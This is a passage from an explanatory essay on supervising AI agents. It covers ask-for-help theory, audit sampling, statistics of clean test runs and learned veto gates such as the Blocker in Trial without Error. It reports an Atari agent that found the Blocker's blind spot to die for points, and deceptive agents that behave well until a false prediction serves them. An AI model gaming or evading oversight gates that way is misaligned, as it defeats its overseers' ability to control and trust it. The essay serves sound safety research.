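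For cases described by n numbers, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Ten numbers would be a modest description of a pair of patient records. Over a million steps they give

T^(−1/21) ≈ 0.52 and T^(41/42) ≈ 720,000 queries.

The manager would answer 72 per cent of the cases herself, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe could still be 52 percentage points below hers. Getting the queries down to a tenth of the steps would take 10⁴² steps. The 52-point figure also leaves out the logarithm in the regret. With the logarithm included and every other constant set to 1, the bound stays above 1 until about 4 × 10⁴¹ steps, and until then it gives no information, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

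These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer queries. They depend on n because each added scale multiplies the number of examples needed to cover the possible cases. Ten examples can cover each tenth of one scale, but covering every combination of tenths on ten scales takes 10 billion. With only two numbers per case, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.06 and 250,000 queries.

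### Actions that change later cases

The 2024 model compares the agent with the supervisor on the same sequence of cases, and the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. But at the clinic, a wrong merge changes the records the agent will see next month, and the agent is also supposed to get work done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments that actions can change permanently and that nobody resets.

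The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can learn which is which only by trying one or asking a mentor. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally bad, so the agent is doing as well as it still can. The 2025 definition compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a wrong first action adds to the agent's regret at every later step.

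The proof has three stages. It starts with an algorithm that sees the correct answer at every step and converts it into one that sees answers only at random queries. The familiarity check then turns that into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The last stage shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor:

shortfall in total reward ≤ (T + 1) · regret in avoiding catastrophe

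The proof treats any departure from what the supervisor would have done as a "catastrophe". A departure reduces reward by at most one unit on each later step, or about T in total over T steps. If the total chance of departing shrinks to zero, so does the average reward lost per step.

The number of queries now grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 534,000 queries instead of 720,000, and queries fall to a tenth of the steps after 10²² steps instead of 10⁴². The reward guarantee improves just as slowly, since the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/22) and is still about 0.53 of the maximum reward per step after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect starting with a set of recorded decisions could improve the rates considerably, since the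 agent would not have to cover the whole space with queries.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Both theorems assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several ways of deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which trained agents are known to pursue a stand-in instead of the real goal, which is to reach the coin. Asking consistently improved performance. But the methods that relied on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had made mistakes, and further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Asking late is still useful in a game, but it would not prevent an irreversible deletion.

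*YRC-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this kind in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, with programs acting as the expert. The methods had to be finalized before any interaction with the expert. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three. A clinic could not assume that the best detector in such a comparison would work on patient records.

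*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a Bayesian trigger instead of a distance. Its agent falls back on mentors when its expected future reward drops to a set low level, and a theorem shows this happens rarely. However, no program can decide in every case whether the trigger condition holds.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has nobody to ask and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches the agent nothing. They proved that an agent that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss if extreme cases are common enough. If every case is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can safely learn which ones it could handle, and the best course is never to act. A supervisor's answer is valuable because the agent can learn about a dangerous case without having to act on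 it.

### The Oversight Game

So far the supervisor has answered whenever the agent asked. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), she also chooses whether to oversee. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. An added control layer chooses to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", while the supervisor simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she oversees. In the other three combinations, the proposed action goes ahead.

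So a human who wants to oversee can't stop an AI that plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily. The rule also makes their system weaker than a gate in the surrounding software, which would hold the action whether or not the AI asked.

Their main theorem concerns a switch from asking to playing in a single situation, with everything else unchanged. If the switch doesn't make the AI worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. This requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which each player's expected total reward splits into two parts:

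AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy

When the AI switches from asking to playing, its own extra term stays the same, so any gain must come from the shared part, Φ. The human gets the same gain in Φ, but her extra term may change. A second condition, the ask-burden assumption, requires that her extra term not fall when the AI asks less. The condition could fail if a manager valued queries for their own sake, perhaps because they kept her familiar with the records.

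The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. The theorem is then obvious, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. The hard part is writing a reward that reflects what the human cares about. Overman and Bayati's version subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing, but somebody must still list which actions are unsafe in each situation. If the two rewards differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the human's loss from the switch can reach 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. When γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 400κ.

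In their first experiment, they trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava across its route in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and replaced a dangerous move with a random safe one. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players' rates of intervention fell from about 50 per cent of steps to 28 per cent.

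The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions didn't specify which guests or for how long. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human. In risky situations, the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the "human" oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent.

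This is a much better balance than the theorems of Plaut and colleagues guarantee, but the players had advantages that a clinic lacks. They learned from penalties for simulated violations, whereas Plaut's agent has to avoid even the first violation. The task's rules also ensured a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the supervisor oversaw, so the supervisor never approved a bad action. A real supervisor may lack information the agent has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) starts from that problem and gives the example of a coding agent that has read a codebase and has information about possible failures that its supervisor can't see.

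### Auditing a random sample of predicted judgements

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposed a design that needs far fewer queries. The system predicts what a human would say about each decision and acts on the prediction. It sends a randomly chosen fraction of cases, perhaps 0.001 per cent, to a real person.

At that rate, a million decisions need about ten human answers. Since the person can answer long after the system has acted, she can spend hours on a decision the machine made in a second. Christiano thought that predictions of such careful judgement might be better than the live judgement of someone under pressure. He suggested testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision and seeing whether the AI or a hurried human better predicted the result of long deliberation. If the predictor is good, most remaining failures will be ones a human supervisor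 would also have allowed, but a weak predictor will let the system make errors she would have caught.

The system must be unable to predict the coin. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that cases are chosen for human labelling after the system has decided what to do. The system therefore can't limit its good behaviour to cases that someone will check, and the audited cases can't differ noticeably from the rest.

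The audits also give an estimate of how often the predictions are wrong. Let dᵢ be 1 if the human would disagree with decision i and 0 if she wouldn't, let qᵢ be 1 if she audits it and 0 if she doesn't, and let p be the audit rate. The estimate of the total number of disagreements is

Σ qᵢ · dᵢ / p

Each disagreement enters the sum with probability p and counts as 1/p when it does, so its expected contribution is p · 1/p = 1. The estimate is therefore right on average if the coin is independent of the decision. Plaut and colleagues prove the same fact as a lemma and use it in the first stage of their 2025 proof. If the clinic's manager audits 1 per cent of a million decisions and disagrees with 30, the estimate is 3,000 disagreements. The clinic can also audit deletions at 50 per cent and reminders at 0.1 per cent, as long as it counts each disagreement as 1 divided by the audit rate for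 that type of action.

This works well for common errors. With 3,000 true disagreements and a 1 per cent audit rate, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 545. But if exactly one of the million decisions is a catastrophe, the estimated number of catastrophes is 0 with a probability of 99 per cent and 100 with a probability of 1 per cent, so it averages 1 but never equals 1. Even with 100 catastrophic decisions, there is a 37 per cent chance that the manager audits none of them, and at Christiano's example rate of 0.001 per cent the chance is 99.9 per cent. An audit that finds a catastrophic decision cannot prevent it if the feedback arrives after the action.

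Christiano addressed such events in a 2016 post, *learning with catastrophes*, where he defined a catastrophe as something so bad that it must not happen even once. He proposed that, before the system acts, a second program invent situations in which it might do something catastrophic. A judge examines the results, and the failures become training examples. The system starts its real task only when the second program can no longer find failures. He didn't think this could work on its own, because the search may miss a situation that leads to catastrophe, and a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human judge.

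## How much a record of agreement or clean test runs can establish

After a year of approvals and audits, the clinic knows how often the manager agreed with its agent and how many actions went through without a known problem. It wants to use this record to decide what the agent may do without her approval. That is hard because the harms that matter most are usually rare, so even a long record may contain none of them.

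### High agreement without protection

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A gate that approves everything agrees with a perfect judge 99.99 per cent of the time but stops none of the harmful actions. A gate that blocks 8 of the harmful actions, misses 2 and also blocks 40 harmless ones disagrees with the judge 42 times, so its agreement rate is only 99.958 per cent. A clinic that chose the gate with the higher agreement rate would therefore choose the one that approves everything.

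Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two graders that pass every submission and so always agree. One partial remedy is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them approves:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the gate that approves everything, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 99.99 per cent, so kappa is 0. For the useful gate, kappa is about 0.28. Kappa ranks the two gates correctly, but the clinic needs the missed-harm rate itself, because nobody could tell from 0.28 alone that the useful gate misses a fifth of the harms.

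To measure how often the gate misses harmful actions, the clinic needs harmful examples, but a random sample of 1,000 past actions has only about a one in ten chance of containing any. Jarmak recommends drawing a fixed number of cases from each category, including rare ones, and weighting the results by real frequencies to estimate overall performance. The clinic could write 40 harmful proposals, such as deleting the only note of an allergy, and mix them with ordinary ones. If the gate blocks all 40, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident that the gate misses less than about 7 per cent of harmful actions, provided the invented harms resemble real ones.

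### What an unbroken run of successes rules out

The 7 per cent comes from a calculation that applies to any series of trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the clinic can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. To claim 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean runs.

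Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a later paper from the company behind the per-skill promotion scheme, apply the exact formula to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9 per cent. The chance that the next action fails would be lower, at 1 in 12, if every failure rate were equally likely beforehand. An agent that fails on one action in four would still pass ten reviews in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so ten approvals are weak evidence against a failure rate that high.

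Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the agent's 3,000 clean runs were deletions, the upper limit on the failure rate for deletions is about 10 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long. If the agent deleted Jeanne Moreau's record, the run would count as clean for two years, until a doctor needed to know about her allergy.

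Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the fleet's true rate were 20 per cent below the human one, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference.

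More common harms require less testing. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Using more cars also shortens the test, since 10,000 cars on the same schedule would cover the 275 million miles in six and a half weeks. A software supplier could likewise pool results from thousands of clinics. But the formula assumes independent trials, and copies of one agent are likely to fail on the same kinds of patient record.

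Published test results have a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as n, the number of independent trials. If a developer reports 0 per cent without stating the number of trials or the rounding, the true count may also not be zero.

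*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a model fails without waiting for rare failures to occur. Two thousand runs of a model typically produced no failures, which leaves any rate up to about 1 in 670 possible. The method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's scores for possible next words, which makes failures common enough to count. It then extrapolates from those counts to the failure rate of the model as deployed. The estimate is reliable only if the failure rate changes in a regular way between the altered model and the deployed one.

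### Checks that make the same mistakes

Adding a second check looks cheaper than collecting 30,000 clean runs. Suppose the manager and an automatic checker each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the checker learned from the manager's past decisions, it may miss exactly the harms that she misses, and the joint rate is then 10 per cent. With m as the share that each one misses and r as the correlation between their misses,

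both miss = m² + r · m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent checks.

*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation services, uses one AI system to write up meetings with clients and another to judge the write-ups. Human reviewers taught the judging system what a good write-up looks like. As use grows, they read everything it flags but only a sample of the rest. If the reviewers tend to overlook some distortion, such as a client's sarcasm written down as fact, the judging system may have learned to overlook it too. Reading a larger sample wouldn't help, because the reviewers would tend to overlook the distortion there as well.

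Two checks can also fail together without any shared training. Jeanne Moreau's record had no entries for four years, so deleting it would look harmless both in a simulated week and to a manager who glanced at the file. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats a shared language model as a source of correlated failures among a care robot's safety layers. One layer relies on a model of the robot's motion that shares no parameters with the language model, which makes the overlap in failures easier to estimate.

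Independence between two checks is hard to demonstrate. Taneja and Weber had claimed that their tool, which examines agents' commands, was independent of the scanners in a public registry of agent add-ons because the two sets of warnings hardly overlapped. They withdrew the claim because a small overlap may only mean that one check gives far more warnings than the other. By chance, 754 of the 66,192 add-ons would have had warnings from both, and 680 did. The warnings were therefore close to independent, but nobody knew which add-ons were harmful, so nobody could compare which harmful ones each check missed. A clinic could make that comparison by giving both of its checks the same set of known harms and counting how many get past both.

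### Errors in the simulator

A simulation gate can produce thousands of clean runs overnight, but they are evidence of how the AI behaves in the simulator. Let e be the largest gap, at any single step, between an event's probability in the simulator and its real probability (the total variation distance). These errors can add up, so the simulated and real probabilities of an event over H steps may differ by as much as H × e. If e is 0.01 and there are 50 steps, the difference could be as large as 0.5.

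Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that simple addition overstates the problem, because a run that has already departed from reality can't depart from it a second time. At least a share 1 − e of the overlap between simulation and reality survives each step, which gives a limit of

1 − (1 − e)^H

For the same numbers this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Lobel and Parr also proved that no lower limit holds in general, using an example in which each step carries a small chance of entering a state with no way out, as with irreversible harms. Suppose the clinic's simulator omits a software fault that has a 1 per cent chance each day of permanently corrupting a merged file. A 50-day simulation would show no corrupt files, but the fault would corrupt about 39 per cent of the real ones.

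More simulated runs don't reduce this error. After 3,000 clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent for the harm rate inside the simulation, but the real rate could still be about 40 per cent. To keep the simulator's contribution below 0.1 per cent over 50 steps, e would have to be about 1 in 50,000. Developers would need at least 150,000 error-free comparisons with the real system to confirm a figure that small. The calculation also assumes that the agent acts the same way in the simulation and the real system, which is false if it recognises the simulation.

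### Writing a promotion rule

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent moves up a stage in a skill when its correction rate has fallen over three windows of work and is below a ceiling, enough outputs pass the quality scorer (if there is one), and a human agrees. The designer has to set the window's length, the gap between the windows compared, the ceiling, the scorer's pass mark, the share of outputs that must reach it, and two triggers for demotion. Weber and Taneja give a value only for the gap, three windows, which they chose to allow for normal variation but don't support with data. Their pilot compared ways of producing answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them. It did not test promotion, so they have no evidence for any of the thresholds.

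Luck matters a good deal under this rule. With windows of 100 merges and a ceiling of 3 per cent, an agent whose true correction rate stays at 5 per cent would meet both correction-rate conditions in about one window out of five. The manager could refuse to sign, but she would be basing her decision on the same misleadingly low correction rate. Two corrections in 100 merges are compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, twice the ceiling.

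In their later paper, Taneja and Weber instead derive the threshold from the failure rate an operator will accept. The agent needs consecutive approvals, so a rejection resets the count to zero.

| Accepted failure rate | Examples | Clean approvals in a row | Expected total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reading files, editing documentation | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 |
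| 2% | Changing business logic | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None assigned | 598 | 3,807 |
| 0% | Deleting a code repository, changing access rights | No number is enough | – |

The last column assumes that the agent's true failure rate equals the accepted rate, so rejections keep interrupting the series. The numbers of approvals are calculated from the accepted rates, but the rates themselves are a choice. Even the stricter rates allow many failures in total. At 0.5 per cent, an agent fails an average of five times in 1,000 unattended actions.

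Other published thresholds have no better support. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority after about 95 per cent of its actions are approved without changes, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy, but lets the engineers choose both numbers. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent has been tested enough.

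The clinic can still write a defensible rule for merges. The rule might require 300 consecutive merges without a harmful error, which limits the failure rate to about 1 per cent, and correct handling of 40 planted pairs of records that look like duplicates but belong to different patients. Only merges would count towards this record. If the clinic kept separate histories for many types of action, it would also need a stricter confidence level for each, because out of 100 types with failure rates just at the limit, about five would pass a 95 per cent test by luck.

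The clinic should write the rule down, including what counts as a harmful error, before it looks at the results. Otherwise, as Jarmak warns, it can adjust the threshold to justify a decision it has already made. Recidiviz grades errors by severity, so that a misplaced timestamp doesn't count the same as a note that could affect someone's liberty. The limits on both grades of error tighten at each phase, though Inagaki gives no figures for them. Volume caps contain early mistakes but make evidence slow to collect. In the second phase, when humans still read every write-up, the cap is 50 meetings a week, so collecting 3,000 clean write-ups would take more than a year.

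The rule also has to cover demotion. Weber and Taneja give two triggers for it, a high correction rate and unfamiliar inputs, but neither covers a new model version. Jarmak argues that a track record belongs to one combination of model, instructions and surrounding software, and that changing any of them reopens the question of whether the system is reliable. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, includes automatic demotion if a model upgrade worsens results on replayed tests. The clinic could go further and return merges to the approval stage after any model update, or after a single merge of two different patients' records.

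A history of approvals also leaves out the failures that the reviewer missed, and no threshold corrects for this. If the manager notices only half of the bad merges, an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time will appear to fail 1 per cent of the time. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that they know of no way to estimate from the approval history alone how often the agent would fail without review. The clinic would need other evidence, such as a second person checking a sample of merges against the full files.

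### From small actions to large ones

Suppose the clinic accepts one bad merge in 100 and considers a bad deletion 100 times worse. To keep the expected harm per action the same, it can accept only one bad deletion in 10,000, so it needs 30,000 clean deletions before promotion. At 200 deletions a year, that would take 150 years. The 300 merges would take far less time, so the clinic may be tempted to count them towards deletions.

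Some of that evidence does carry over, because both actions depend on recognising duplicates. An agent that often merged the wrong patients should not delete anything. But a merge keeps the contents of both files, so a thousand good merges give no evidence that the agent looks for an allergy note before deleting a file. Jarmak makes the same point about an agent that has safely restarted a service hundreds of times and now proposes to replace the system's credentials. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that the same confidence requires stronger evidence when a system's actions are hard to reverse, and that one successful demonstration reveals little about rare disasters.

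A deceptive agent would make the problem worse. The treacherous models in the 2021 dispute predict the supervisor accurately until a false prediction serves their goals. Such an agent would build a perfect record on reminders and merges. An honest agent would behave the same way, so no number of small actions could distinguish the two.

Taneja and Weber bar 13 of their 33 types of action from promotion, arguing that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Jarmak likewise always requires human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. The clinic could also change the action so that "delete" moves a file to an archive that doctors can still search. A mistake like Jeanne Moreau's would then be recoverable, and the clinic could accept a higher failure rate that a few hundred clean runs might establish.

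## Experiments in which a program learns a supervisor's vetoes

The gate that would save a clinic's manager the most time is a program that learns from her refusals and then blocks actions on her behalf. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built such a program for three Atari video games.

Saunders and colleagues trained their agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and repeats the ones that earn points. Such an agent normally learns that a move is disastrous by making it. The researchers wanted an agent to master a game without making any disastrous moves.

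### Four and a half hours of supervision

In each game, one kind of event counted as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the real game but is easy to recognise. In Space Invaders it was shooting the barriers that protect the player, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote. A person can avert all of these at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the games.

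For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers supervised the agent by watching every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to predict these vetoes from the saved frames and proposed moves. They set its threshold to let through as few catastrophes as possible, accepting more false alarms. The agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker to block catastrophic moves.

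Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

### An agent that found the gate's mistake

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had done much worse. Deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames, then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. They rose because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Saunders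 and colleagues presume that this position looked too different from the others for the Blocker to detect the danger.

The researchers went back to the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. For a clinic, the quick correction is encouraging, but it is worrying that a few careless labels had caused most of the deaths and gone unnoticed for 16 million frames.

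The agent got past the Blocker without needing to understand it. Random exploration led it to the corner, and it learned to return because it scored points there. Statistics based on past runs can't predict this, because they are reliable only if future cases resemble past ones, and this agent kept changing its behaviour until it found an error by the Blocker that earned it points.

The Pong Blocker passed a similar test. It stopped every catastrophe attempted by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It also worked on agents designed differently from the one it had learned on. These results suggest that a learned blocker can stop an agent that has a motive to get past it, at least when the harm is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

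### Why penalties without blocking never reached zero

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but had nothing blocking their actions after the supervised phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could win in a game. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

An agent that learns only from penalties has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which explains the early catastrophes but not the later ones. To explain the later ones, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted a forbidden move while the Blocker was stopping it. It did so about 12 times in 1,000 games. When the agent always chose its top-rated move, instead of sometimes choosing at random, the rate was higher, at 79 in 1,000. Switching off further learning instead cut the rate to 3 in 1,000, and making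 both changes brought it to zero.

The agent kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden zone. Once it stayed out, it stopped receiving penalties there, and continued training on other situations changed the same network until the agent again treated entering the zone as acceptable. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3, and it had to cause occasional catastrophes to relearn to avoid them.

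If the clinic removes a gate because its agent has a good record, but the agent continues to learn, the agent may soon lose the habits that produced that record.

### The cost of teaching the gate

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see. For Pong this gives

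0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure is this low because a new agent moved towards the forbidden zone once in every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, it did so only about once in 100,000. If the rate had been that low from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous supervision.

The safer the agent, the more human time it takes to train a gate for it. If one in 10,000 of the clinic agent's proposals is harmful and the manager takes ten seconds over each proposal, she would need about 3,300 hours to collect 120 harmful examples. That is well over a year of full-time work, and patient records are much harder to judge than the position of a paddle. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale even to some other Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent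 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all.

"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the supervisor's work. The most practical is to look for catastrophes deliberately, for example with an agent that explores aggressively at first or practises causing them in a simulation. The clinic could write its own harmful proposals, as it would to test a gate, but the Blocker would then learn only the harms that somebody had thought of, and the trouble in Road Runner came from an unanticipated one. The paper also suggests letting the supervisor take breaks while the agent is far from danger. However, the program that calls her back must then recognise every new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem.

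### Robots that hand back control

The Blocker ran without human help once the supervisor left. Several robot-learning systems instead keep an expert available, so their designers must decide when to involve the expert. These systems build on DAgger, a training method in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the robot reached through its own actions.

SafeDAgger hands over control when it predicts an error. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to steer a simulated racing car from camera images and another to predict, without asking, whether its steering would differ too much from a reference driver's:

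(car's steering angle − reference driver's steering angle)² > 0.0025

When a second network flags a situation as unsafe, a reference driver takes over the car. Under this arrangement, a car that had learned only from recorded driving drove without crashing, with the reference driver in control 7.11 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of extra training on the flagged situations, the car managed without the reference driver. The tests covered three tracks, with at most three laps on each. The reference driver was also a program with exact data on every nearby car, so it could take over instantly, which a person not watching the road could not do.

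A learner's action can be close to the expert's and still be unsafe. A small steering error that is harmless on an open road can be dangerous beside a wall, and the learner may match the expert by luck. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore also measures the learner's uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same data and lets the learner act only if their average action is close to the expert's and the networks agree with one another. This is a practical counterpart to the theoretical imitator that acts only when all plausible models of its supervisor agree.

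In one experiment, Menda and colleagues trained ten networks to balance a pendulum and set each rule to let the learner act in the same share of possible situations. The doubt rule chose situations near those the expert had already demonstrated. The rule based on similarity to the expert chose scattered and often dangerous situations where the learner's action happened to match the expert's. In a second experiment, with a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert. That score was only a stand-in for safety, since nothing in the simulation counted as an accident.

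The combined rule saves the expert no work during training. When doubt is high, the expert acts, and when doubt is low, the rule still compares the learner's action with the expert's. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, describes the expert as supplying an action at every step. A rule based on doubt alone would not need the expert's action when doubt is low, but it also would not limit how far the learner's actions could then differ from the expert's.

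Checking only whether the networks disagree also misses situations that are familiar but difficult. A robot may have seen a hundred demonstrations of fitting a ring over a peg and still jam the ring. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), calls for help if the networks disagree or if the robot's estimated chance of completing the task is too low. The supervisor sets a limit on requests for help, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the program uses past data to choose thresholds that meet it.

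Hoque and colleagues compared four methods on the ring-and-peg task in simulation. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with fewer, longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, a person watches throughout and decides when to step in.

| Method | Interventions per successful attempt | Successes with help | Successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 4.00 | 17 of 20 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.73 | 11 of 20 | 48 of 100 |
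| HG-DAgger | 1.15 | 20 of 20 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1.35 | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |

LazyDAgger interrupts less than half as often as SafeDAgger but fails three times as often. ThriftyDAgger appears to avoid this trade-off, though its 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. It also reduces interruptions more than it reduces the supervisor's work. During training, the supervisor made 44 moves per successful attempt, compared with 20 for SafeDAgger. The 1 per cent budget applied separately to disagreement and to risk, so the robot called for help on nearly 2 per cent of steps. When Hoque and colleagues removed the disagreement trigger, successes with help fell to 12 of 20, and without the risk trigger they were 18 of 20.

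Reducing interruptions matters when the supervisor has other things to do. Ten volunteers each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the volunteers handled 7.9 interventions and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 22.1 interventions and 3.0 tasks with SafeDAgger. The volunteers also found nearly twice as many pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger.

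Cohen and colleagues point out that experiments of this sort also rely on an environment that can be restarted, so a simulated crash provides useful training data and does no lasting harm. A deletion at the clinic would also provide useful training data, but the patient's record would be permanently lost.

### Asking when several options remain

The thresholds in these experiments were set by trial and error or by a budget, so none of them guaranteed a particular success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that guarantees one. For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo discards the options below a threshold. The robot acts if one option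 is left and asks for help if there are more.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's confidence is unreliable. It requires N example cases with known correct answers. For each case, KnowNo calculates 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. With ε as the acceptable failure rate, it sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes

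q = the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

and then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

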